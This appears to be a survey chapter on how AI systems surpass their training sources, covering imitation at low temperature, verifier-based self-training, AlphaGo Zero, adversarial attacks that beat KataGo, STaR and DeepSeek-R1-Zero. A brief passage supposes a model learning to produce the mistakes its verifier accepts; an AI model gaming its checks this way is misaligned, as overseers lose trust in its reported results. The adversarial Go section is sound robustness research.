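A language model has a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly it favours probable options. At temperature 1 it uses the learned probabilities as they are, and near 0 it almost always takes the most probable option. Suppose 100 chess players each have a 40% chance of finding the best move in a certain position, and their mistakes are spread evenly over 20 other moves. A model that imitates them perfectly at temperature 1 also finds the best move 40% of the time. But each bad move has a probability of only 3%, so near temperature 0 the model plays the best move almost every time, as if the players had voted and it had chosen their most common move. If the players' mistakes were all the same bad move, that move would have a probability of 60%, and the model would play it almost every time instead.

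Zhang and colleagues proved that if a single expert answers perfectly except for occasional random mistakes, a model that imitates only this expert will outperform the expert at a low enough temperature.

The researchers tested the idea on human games from the chess website Lichess, drawn from a database of about a billion. They trained three small transformers to predict the written record of each game one character at a time, without giving them a board, the rules or the players' ratings. The models learned only from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. Each model then played 300 games against weakened versions of the chess program Stockfish, and forfeited any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

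At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. The weaker model was therefore much stronger than its teachers, since a player rated 450 to 500 points above an opponent should score well over 90% against them. Most of the gain came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions, as one would expect if weak players mostly lose through occasional blunders.

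The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. Stronger players also chose less varied moves in common positions, so a vote among them has less to correct. A vote can remove blunders that most players avoid, but it can't supply an idea that they all lack. Zhang and colleagues say that their results aren't evidence of new abstract reasoning.

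### Experts who write about what they know

The proof also fails when people write mostly about their own subjects. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are always right in their own field and always wrong in the other's, and each writes 90% of the text about their own field. On a test split equally between the two fields, each scores 50%. A plain imitator scores 90%, even at temperature 1, because nine out of ten examples on any question came from the person who knows the answer.

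Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, state the general condition for two experts a and b. Write r_x(f_a) for the score of expert a on question x, and g(a|x) for the probability that a text about x comes from a. The imitator can beat both experts only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b)\big)\big(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x)\big)\Big] > 0,$$

which means that whoever is better on a question also tends to write more about it. The imitator's lead over the average of the two experts is exactly half this quantity. In the example it is half of 0.8, which takes the score from 50% to 90%.

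To test these effects, Abreu and colleagues invented people and places, so that the facts could not appear in any model's earlier training data, and trained language models on paragraphs by simulated experts. When 100 experts each knew a random 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a model at temperature 0 answered more than 80% of questions correctly. When the experts specialised and wrote mainly about what they knew, accuracy approached 100% with enough experts, even though each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

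The harder test used questions that no single expert could answer. For instance, one expert might know who founded a company and another where that founder was born, so saying where the company's founder was born would take both. The model got 34% of these questions right, compared with 20% for guessing from simple statistical patterns. Rewording the training paragraphs in several ways raised this to 37%. When the model first wrote down the intermediate fact, it got more than 60% right. This is amplification on a small scale, since the model had learned both facts but often couldn't combine them without writing one down.

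So the limit for a good imitator is closer to what its teachers know together than to what any one of them knows. For a model trained on much of the internet, that is already far broader than any individual's knowledge. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework does not cover the discovery of skills that none of the teachers had.

### Selecting answers by checking them

A system that has to find new answers can produce its own attempts and train on those that pass a check. Suppose that a share p of its answers to a question are right, and that a verifier accepts right answers at rate a and wrong ones at rate b. Of all the answers, a share pa are right and accepted, while (1 − p)b are wrong and accepted. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

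$$p' = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)\,b}.$$

With p = 0.2, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, this is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. If the model learns to answer as well as the accepted examples and the process repeats with p = 0.69, the result is 95%. The reason for the fast rise is easier to see in odds:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by a/b, which is 9 here, so they go from 1:4 to 9:4 and then to 81:4. Even a poor verifier helps if its errors are independent from round to round, though it needs more rounds.

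| Right answers accepted (a) | Wrong answers accepted (b) | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 20% | 69% | 95% |
| 60% | 40% | 20% | 27% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 60% | 20% | 14% | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When a = b, the verifier doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, so selecting with it changes nothing. When p = 0, there are no right answers to select, however good the verifier is, so imitation matters as a starting point. Jason Wei, in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, writes that imitation is useful for getting a model's success rate above zero, after which the model does better to learn from its own attempts. A very small p is enough in principle, but if only one answer in a million is right, the system has to generate about a million answers to find one to learn from.

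The formula assumes that the new model matches the filtered data, so any loss in training reduces the gain. It also applies to each question separately. Suppose a model is always right on a fifth of its questions and always wrong on the others. Its overall accuracy is 20%, and the verifier above would turn its answers into a collection that is 69% right. This increase occurs only because answers to the easy questions now make up more of the collection, and a model trained on it would still fail all the hard ones.

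Independence is the assumption that fails most easily. Suppose the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers because it always misses one kind of mistake, and rejects 10% of right answers because it always rejects one style. The first round still gives 69% accuracy. But every answer that survives, right or wrong, is of a kind that the verifier always accepts, so further rounds remove nothing and accuracy stays at 69%. It can even fall if the model learns to produce the mistakes that the verifier accepts. Once the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, each further round makes the model worse.

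### Measuring the generation–verification gap

How large are these gains when a model has to check its own work? Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this for base models. Let J(f) be the average score of a model f, and let f[w_g] be the same model after a verifier g has reweighted or filtered its answers. The generation–verification gap is then

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w_g]\big) - J(f).$$

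In the worked example the gap is 69% − 20%, or 49 percentage points. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. Here it is 49/80, or about 61%. If training on the filtered answers loses at most ε of the score, the new model improves by at least the gap minus ε.

The researchers had models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families write 128 answers to each question and grade every answer. On school and competition mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing from their own grading, although they got some answers right. Among larger models, the relative gap grew with the amount of computation used in pre-training, at least when the model wrote out its reasoning before giving a grade. This suggests that better imitation gives bootstrapping a better starting point, because it improves the model's grading as well as its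 answers.

On trivia questions, the gap was close to zero at every size. Qwen-2 72B, with 72 billion parameters, answered 41% correctly and gained less than one percentage point by checking its own answers. A model that never learned a date has little to check it against. The Sudoku results are more surprising, because checking a completed grid is much easier than filling it in, yet only the largest models benefited on small 4-by-4 puzzles. Qwen-2 72B solved 9% at first and about 26% after filtering, while smaller models in the same family gained practically nothing. Even when checking is easy in theory, a model must be able to carry out the check to benefit from it.

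Song and colleagues also used different models as generator and verifier. The gap grew with the size of the verifier and shrank with the size of the generator, because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. A fixed verifier is therefore likely to become less useful as the model it checks improves.

They then repeated the loop on school mathematics. The formula with fixed a and b predicts steady progress towards 100%, but the measured gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The models' answers also became less varied. The researchers tracked this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. It rose for small k, so a typical attempt improved, but it fell for large k, which means the model no longer solved some problems it used to solve occasionally. Song and colleagues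 think the verifier may be rejecting answers that are rare but correct. This would move those problems towards p = 0, where further selection cannot help.

This is much closer to the verifier that repeats its mistakes than to the one with independent errors. Combining several kinds of check helped, as expected if their mistakes partly differ. With Qwen-2 72B, three ways of grading gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points when used separately, and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three. The experiments used small and medium-sized models from 2024 or earlier, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to current systems. But a better model would still have the underlying problem that its checks and answers come from the same source.

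### Sharpening what a model already contains

Checking its own answers can help a model improve, even though it can't create information merely by processing its own output, according to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model can contain knowledge that is hard to get out, and that self-training makes it easier to reach. The gain is in computation. For instance, all of Go follows from rules that fit on a page, so perfect play adds no information to them, but nobody can work it out just by reading the rules.

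Huang and colleagues analyse a very simple form of self-checking, in which the model scores an answer by the probability it assigns to the whole answer. They call training towards high-scoring answers "sharpening". A model that picks the likeliest token at each step doesn't always produce the most probable answer. Suppose an answer can begin with A, at 60%, or B, at 40%. After A there are five equally likely continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 12%. After B, one continuation has a probability of 90%, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%. Choosing one token at a time leads to A, although the most probable answer starts with B. Finding the most probable answer can be extremely hard when answers are long, but scoring any given answer is easy.

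The cost of sharpening depends on how often the model already produces its most probable answer, y*(x). Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

If the best answer comes up once in 50 attempts on every question, the coefficient is 50. A few hard questions can make it much larger. If the best answer comes up once in a million attempts on 1% of questions, those questions alone contribute 10,000.

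The researchers proved that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and scores them needs a number of samples m of at least about

$$m \gtrsim \frac{C \log|\Pi|}{\epsilon^2\,\big(1+\log(C/\epsilon)\big)},$$

where C is an upper limit on the coverage coefficient, Π is the set of models under consideration, and ε is the share of questions on which the method may fail. They also proved that a simple method nearly reaches this limit: sample many answers to each question, keep the most probable one, and fine-tune the model on the results. This assumes that the network can represent the improved policy. It is a more exact version of the point about p, since progress gets more expensive as good answers become rarer.

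Reinforcement learning can sometimes avoid needing so many samples by exploring deliberately. Huang and colleagues proved that if an answer's score depends in a simple way on d known features, the number of samples needs to grow only as a fixed power of d, even when the coverage coefficient grows exponentially with d. The learner can use the answers it has seen to work out where better ones are likely to be. The theorem shows that rare answers need not be an absolute barrier, but real language models don't have such a simple structure, so it doesn't establish how often a real system could find them.

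The team had seven models answer mathematics, logic and science questions up to 50 times each, and kept the most probable answer. This always beat a single random answer, and for every model it beat choosing one token at a time on at least one set of questions. Most of the benefit came within the first 10 or 20 samples. Fine-tuning then built part of the gain into the model. The small model Phi-3.5-mini had a relative gain in accuracy of about 19% on a set of hard mathematics problems, but only about 2% on easier ones. The team chose favourable cases for fine-tuning, using pairs of models and tasks where sampling had already worked well.

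Sometimes more samples made the results worse. With a weak model, probability was a poor guide to correctness. Short answers also tend to have higher probability, because each extra token lowers the total, so the method could select answers that left out useful working. These failures are consistent with the theorems, which concern the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is true. If a misconception is more common in the training text than the correct answer, sharpening may just make the model repeat the misconception more reliably.

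An outside check changes this because it adds information the model didn't supply. A proof checker is no more likely to accept a wrong proof because the model produces it often. With such a checker, b stays close to zero even as the model improves, and the remaining difficulty is producing right answers often enough for the model to learn from them.

### Can a model imitate learning itself?

In all these loops, people's training code changes the model's parameters, or weights, after each round. A person learns without anyone making such changes from outside. The alignment researchers Steven Byrnes and Cole Wyeth disagree about whether a model could also acquire this ability by imitation or could copy only the results of learning. The question arose from Wyeth's proposal to build safe AI from close imitations of people. Byrnes objected that a person can spend months working out something new,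 and that a copy that can't would lack most of what makes the person useful.

Byrnes suggested a test in which AlphaZero trains by self-play until it reaches a chess rating of 2500 on the Elo scale, about grandmaster level, and then stops. A transformer learns to imitate the record of the whole rise from 0 to 2500. Then, with its weights frozen and no self-play allowed, it tries to continue the improvement to 3500. A player rated 2500 would expect to score only about one point in every 300 games against an opponent at that level. Both men agree that a network can easily copy AlphaZero as it is at any one moment, and the test would show whether it can also copy the way AlphaZero gets better.

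Byrnes was sure it would fail, and Wyeth at first agreed, because he thought efficient continual learning was still an unsolved problem. But he expected future imitation learners to succeed if they had a chess simulator and could play about as many games as AlphaZero did. He saw no reason in principle why a system couldn't learn by imitation to run a learning process.

Byrnes (2026) explains his doubt in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program, including AlphaZero's learning algorithm, and would eventually find the right one. A real transformer can only learn to do what a transformer with fixed weights can do. To imitate AlphaZero's learning, it would have to reproduce the effects of millions of weight updates, each building on earlier ones, in its temporary internal activity alone. Byrnes thinks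 the only practical way to find out where those updates lead is to carry them out, and a system that does so is running a learning algorithm rather than imitating one.

One reader of the post stated the limit more precisely, saying that in a single pass a transformer can carry out only as many learning steps as its number of layers allows, however long its input is. Another replied that a model can write notes to itself. Each note carries a conclusion from the last layer back to the first, so the number of consecutive steps has no fixed limit.

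Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which a model whose training data contain no linear algebra is given a textbook on the subject. To understand eigenvectors, the model must first understand matrices, and it has to build up that understanding in a single pass before it writes the next word. On the next pass it starts again with the same weights, and it can't follow its own notes any better than the textbook. A human student changes while reading, so pages that made no sense a month ago now do. The other reader thought that reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers. Nobody in the discussion had run the experiment, and the answer depends on how much new understanding a network can extract from a well-written page in a single pass.

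The experimental evidence they discussed is slight. One commenter trained a small network to imitate a standard method for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The network saw only 50 steps of the method during training but kept learning successfully up to the 100th. This shows that a network can imitate some learning rules beyond the length of its examples, although this rule involves little more than keeping a tally for each machine. Other readers cited papers on more complex tasks. Byrnes objected that a student who has watched a teacher discover a good strategy may just copy it. His proposed test, a small version of the AlphaZero test, would stop the record well before the teacher has finished improving and check whether the student goes on to do better than anything it was shown.

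The writer Gwern described how a language model might pass a looser version of Byrnes's test. The model could write out a Go board with an estimated value for every point, imagine 14 promising moves and 14 replies to each, and use the resulting positions to correct its estimates. It would then train on the corrected board and continue from there. Gwern's *Dynamic evaluation* describes the underlying technique, in which a model keeps updating its weights on new text while it is in use. Byrnes had few objections to the proposal, but it falls outside his test, which keeps the weights frozen.

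By the end, Wyeth and Byrnes were closer than they first appeared. Wyeth accepted that notes alone probably wouldn't be enough, but leaned towards thinking that occasional fine-tuning on a model's own reasoning would be. Byrnes accepted that if engineers first wrote down a family of learning algorithms, imitation could in principle find the one that best matches a person. He doubts that anyone could search a large family, because trying out even one large learning algorithm takes a lot of computation.

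Bootstrapping doesn't require a frozen model to pass Byrnes's test, because the training code updates the weights between rounds. Byrnes says his argument doesn't show that language models can't become superintelligent. But he also thinks a closed group of language models couldn't invent useful new concepts and train them into their own weights, which would limit bootstrapping. When a reader pointed to a system that had made progress in mathematics in roughly this way, Byrnes replied that it had relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, whereas people did mathematics for centuries without one. This reliance is a real difference from human learning, but it isn't an obstacle in fields where such a checker exists.

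## Experiments with games: from human moves to superhuman play

Board games have rules that determine the result without error, and they provide the clearest complete example of AI progressing from human-like choices to choices no person can match. Most of the evidence comes from Go, in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board.

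### AlphaGo's human start

In October 2015, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. No program had beaten a professional on the full board before, and *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) noted that people had thought this was at least a decade away. AlphaGo had a policy network, which gives a probability for each move, and a value network, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. The policy network first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by reinforcement learning in games against itself. The value network learned to predict who would win those games. During a match, both networks guided a search through continuations. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

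AlphaGo therefore combined imitation, reinforcement learning and amplification by search. But when the search found a better move than the policy network had proposed, the policy network didn't learn from it.

### Training on what search finds

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) closed this gap with a method called expert iteration. The method combines an apprentice, a neural network that picks moves quickly, with an expert, a much slower search that looks ahead. The apprentice plays against itself to produce positions. In each position the expert searches for a better move, and a new apprentice trains to predict the expert's choices. The new apprentice then guides the expert's search, which makes the expert stronger too, and the cycle repeats. This is the same loop as iterated amplification, with search in place of a person who splits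 up questions.

The researchers tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They began with a plain search that used no network. A network trained to imitate this search won 87 of 162 games against it, so distillation lost almost none of the search's strength. When that network guided the search, it beat the plain search in 97% of games. Doubling the amount of plain search won only 56% of games against the original, so the network's guidance helped far more than extra search time. As training continued, networks playing without search became stronger than the full search had been earlier in training.

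The final program started with no knowledge beyond the rules. When both programs ran 10,000 simulations per move, it won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a version of the program that had dominated computer Hex tournaments since 2009. It still won 59% when MoHex ran 100,000. Newer versions were stronger, but the researchers couldn't get them for a comparison.

### Inside AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero applied the same idea to Go later that year. Anthony and colleagues describe it as an independently developed version of expert iteration, trained with about 100,000 times as much computation as theirs. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), give the details. A single network takes a position s and produces a probability p for each move and a value v, its estimate of who will win. Before each move in training, the program runs 1,600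 simulations. Each one starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move a with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

until it reaches a position the search hasn't seen. The network evaluates this position, and the program updates its averages. Q is the average value of the positions reached through a move so far, P is the probability the network first gave the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that look good to the network but that the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as a move gets more attention, so a bad result eventually outweighs a good first impression.

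Suppose the network gives 60% to an obvious capture and 5% to a quiet defensive move. The search tries the capture first, but its average falls when a strong reply turns up. The quiet move holds up better, so more and more simulations follow it. If the search ends with 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on the quiet move and 240 on the capture, their shares are 75% and 15%. These shares, written π, become the network's new target. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

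$$\ell = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here z is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. The first term corrects the network's estimate of who will win. The second is the penalty used for predicting human text, with the search's choices in place of the human writer's. The last term, weighted by λ, keeps the network's parameters θ small. The search provides a detailed target for every move, while the result provides only one bit for the whole game.

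The program also had safeguards against two ways in which bootstrapping can stall. If the network gave a good move almost no probability, the search might never try it, so the program mixed random noise into the first set of probabilities. And a new network had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best before it could produce training games, which stopped a bad round of distillation from spoiling the next one. (Anthony and colleagues managed without this second check in Hex.)

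### Were the human games necessary?

AlphaGo Zero's first training run began with random moves and lasted three days, during which it played 4.9 million games against itself. It overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol after 36 hours. At the end of the run it beat that version 100–0, using four of Google's AI chips against 48. A larger network then trained for 40 days and beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had started from human games, and had itself beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Silver and colleagues measured the programs on the Elo scale, with five seconds per move:

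| Player | Started from | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | Random play | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | Human games | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | Human games | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network and search | Random play | 5,185 |

The network alone, without lookahead, was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan with its full search. Distillation had therefore trained the network to choose moves in a single pass that would previously have required a lot of search. Adding search still raised its rating by 2,130 points, a gap at which the weaker player would win about one game in 200,000 under the Elo formula. *Truth from Zero* (2017) puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best human players, which would place the best humans around 3,600 to 3,700. On these figures, the network was weaker than the best humans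 until it was amplified by search.

The cleanest test of the value of human data compared two networks of the same design. One learned to predict moves in human games from an online Go server, and the other learned only from self-play. On a separate set of professional games, the imitator predicted 54.3% of the moves and the self-taught network 49.0%. The imitator also played better at first, but within 24 hours the self-taught network was beating it, despite being worse at predicting human moves. Still, the self-taught network chose the professional's move about half the time without ever having seen a human game. Many of those moves must therefore be good for reasons that any player can discover with enough play.

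According to Silver and colleagues, starting without human games added only a few hours of training. The match against Master is weaker evidence about the effect of human data, because Master also used hand-designed features. The match shows that a program doesn't need human games, but not that using them does lasting harm.

Rohin Shah argues that an all-purpose improvement step would let one start from random weights. This fits Go well, because search is such a step in Go. Search works partly because even a game of random moves ends with a winner. Random typing would almost never produce a correct proof, so a language model needs human examples much more.

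The method also worked beyond Go. AlphaZero, the more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, played 100 games against the champion chess program Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. AlphaZero made up for searching almost 900 times fewer positions by learning which moves were worth examining.

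Elo ratings measure how reliably one player beats another, so a modest difference in skill can look enormous. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, took a two-stone head start in each of three games against KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program. He thought an even game was hopeless. Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, values the two stones at about 18 points on the board. Shin lost the first game after an unusual early move upset a month of preparation, but won the other two. Some analysts had thought he might need six stones, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, and Shin said he couldn't be confident of winning consistently with two stones. But the result suggests that the best human players, who now train with such programs, are closer to them in skill than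 a gap of 1,500 Elo points implies.

### Simple tricks that beat superhuman programs

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, concludes that programs now learn and reason beyond the human level, at least in the narrow domain of board games. That is true of their average play, but in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found positions in which KataGo, a program that learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does, plays worse than a beginner. They trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo and let the attacker use KataGo's network to predict its replies.

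The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search. A simple rule about passing stopped it completely, so the researchers trained another attacker against the corrected program. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo typically predicts a 99% chance of winning until shortly before it loses the whole group, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

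Training the second attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 search steps per move, far more than superhuman play requires. When KataGo ran 10 million steps per move, which can take over an hour, the attacker won 72% of 50 games. Yet amateurs beat the attacker easily. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from its games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without a computer's help. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones, a handicap that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone.

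A single Elo number can't represent this situation, in which KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacker.

### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developers began to start a small share of its self-play games from ring positions. This almost entirely stopped the original attacker, but further training brought the attacker's win rate back to 47% at 4,096 search steps. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested later versions of this repair and two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Newly trained attackers beat every version:

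| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more such positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

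The attackers had different amounts of training, so the rows don't rank the repairs precisely. But the repairs made attacks take more computation, and more search usually helped the defender. One attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the nine-round version, beat it in 81% of games when it searched 512 steps, but in only 4% when it searched 4,096. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined both types of network and cut an attacking program's success from about 70% to 24%. Since Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack is fairly easy, a new attacker trained against the combined network would be a harder test.

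In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the repair experiments, KataGo's developer attributed the weakness to the games it trains on. Ring-shaped groups are rare in self-play but vary enormously, and the network doesn't generalize to them from ordinary groups. The rules scored every training game correctly, but even a perfect checker can only correct mistakes in games that are played, and self-play did little to encourage games with these groups. KataGo still failed after training on many examples of the trick, which a novice can learn to avoid from a short explanation.

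Tseng and colleagues had expected a reliable system to be easy to build for Go, because Go programs are so far ahead of people and an opponent has few legal moves to exploit. Their failure is a bad sign for systems that face determined opponents in messier settings. Such weaknesses matter less where nobody is searching for them, since KataGo had been in wide use for about three years before anyone reported this one.

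### What makes games easy to learn from

The rules of Go gave AlphaGo Zero an exact simulator as well as a way to determine the winner. The program could work out the position after any sequence of moves, which made its search reliable. A doctor choosing a treatment has no exact simulator of the patient, and a business can't calculate how its competitors will respond to a new price.

AlphaGo Zero could also lose millions of games without hurting anyone, and each game ended with an undisputed result. By contrast, trying out an economic policy may take years, and economists may still disagree about whether it worked.

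Another advantage of self-play is that the opponent improves along with the player, so the player keeps winning about half its games and always has both successes and failures to learn from. Mathematics with a proof checker also has exact rules, trials that use few resources, and clear results, but the difficulty of an unsolved problem doesn't adjust to the solver's ability, so someone has to find problems that the system can solve only some of the time.

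## Experiments with language models: training on their own checked work

In Go, the rules determine whether a program has won. Training a language model on its own answers requires another way to check which are right, and the simplest is to use questions with known answers.

### One round on a school problem

In *STaR* (short for "Self-Taught Reasoner"), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on its own solutions. They had a list of thousands of problems with answers but no working, and a handful of fully worked examples to show the model what working looks like.

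Suppose one of the problems is: "A baker makes 3 trays of 12 rolls and sells 20 rolls. How many are left?" The model sees the worked examples, then this problem, and writes "3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 20 = 16". The list also has 16, so the program keeps the whole solution. On the next problem the model adds two numbers that it should have multiplied, and the program throws that solution away. Once the model has gone through all the problems, the researchers fine-tune GPT-J on the solutions the program kept. The new model then tries every problem again and usually solves a few more, which gives a larger training set for the next round. The researchers start from the original GPT-J each round, because repeatedly training the same model would make it fit the same problems too closely.

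A model learns nothing from problems it never solves (p = 0 in the selection formula). Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the correct answer to each problem it had failed, as a hint, and asked for working that led there. If the model succeeded, they added its solution to the training set without the hint, as though the model had found it unaided.

They tested the method on GSM8K, a collection of about 8,800 word problems like the one about the baker. GPT-J at first solved 3.1% of the test problems. After 36 rounds it solved 10.1%, and 10 more rounds with hints brought it to 10.7%. A copy trained to give answers without showing any working reached 5.8%, although it trained on every training problem and the self-taught model used fewer than a third of them.

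These scores are low, but the model did much better at adding whole numbers. With hints, its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round. After 16 rounds, it correctly answered 89.5% of sums with up to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without the working shown. Without hints, it learned in stages, as in iterated amplification, and generally did poorly on sums of one length until it had mastered sums one digit shorter.

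Checking only the final answer lets bad reasoning through. A model could also get the right answer to the baker's problem by writing "20 − 12 = 8, and 8 × 2 = 16", and the program would keep this nonsense as a good example. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling more varied solutions made such lucky answers more common and the resulting models worse. The problem is especially bad for yes-or-no questions, since about half of all guesses pass.

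Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, ran a similar loop on much stronger models from Google's PaLM 2 family. They had the model write 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems, and kept at most 10 correct solutions per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate the training set. After three rounds, the largest model solved 41.9% of the test problems, a gain of about six percentage points. A single round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%, so repeating the loop helped only slightly.

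Singh and colleagues took about 5,000 problems and fine-tuned one model on a human-written solution to each, and another on a single solution to each that the model had written itself. Surprisingly, the second model did better. They suggest that a model's own solutions are easier to learn from because they are closer to what it would naturally write.

On programming problems, most of the gain came in the first round. The second round made the model worse on new problems, even though its score on the training problems kept rising. There were only 2,342 training problems, and the model probably fit them too closely. With so few problems, the loop can run out of useful practice while the model still has much room to improve.

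### Known answers: DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek's researchers ran the loop on a far larger scale and left out the worked examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. The researchers prompted the model only to give its reasoning and then an answer. A program compared its final answers to mathematics problems with the known ones and ran its code for programming contest problems on test cases. A few rules also governed the format.

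At each training step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others to the same question. If answer i gets reward r_i, its "advantage" is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right, and that right answers get 1 and wrong ones 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one answer is right, its advantage is nearly 3.9, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 get the same reward, there is nothing to compare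 and the question teaches the model nothing. Unlike STaR, the method also learns from wrong answers, and it updates the model after every batch instead of once per round.

Training lasted 10,400 steps and used about 5.3 million answers. Guo and colleagues tracked the model's progress on the 2024 AIME, an invitational mathematics contest for strong American school pupils. The share of problems the model solved in a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the researchers took the most common of several answers, the score was 86.7%. Both final scores are well above the average for human contestants, although the best contestants also score far above that average.

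The model's solutions also grew much longer, up to thousands of tokens, and came to include checks, fresh starts and alternative approaches. At one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became more common. In one solution the model stopped in the middle of an equation and started again. Nobody had given it examples of this at this stage. It learned to think for longer because this led to more right answers, so the loop improved the model's ability to amplify itself. The model also needed room for longer answers, and its scores jumped after step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens.

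R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, since nothing in the reward discouraged this. For the public model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers first collected thousands of examples of clearer, more conversational reasoning. An early version trained on these examples scored only 59.0% on the AIME. Reinforcement learning raised the next version's score to 74.0%, and the finished model reached 79.8%, little better than R1-Zero.

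Rewarding only the final answer also wastes information, because a solution with a slip in its last line gets the same zero as one that was wrong from the start. *Semantic Soft Bootstrapping* (Mitra and Ulukus, 2025) addresses this with a more elaborate form of the STaR hint. A model attempts a problem several times. The researchers show it one of its correct solutions next to one with its most common wrong answer, and ask for a careful explanation that warns against likely mistakes. A program keeps the explanation only if its final answer is right.

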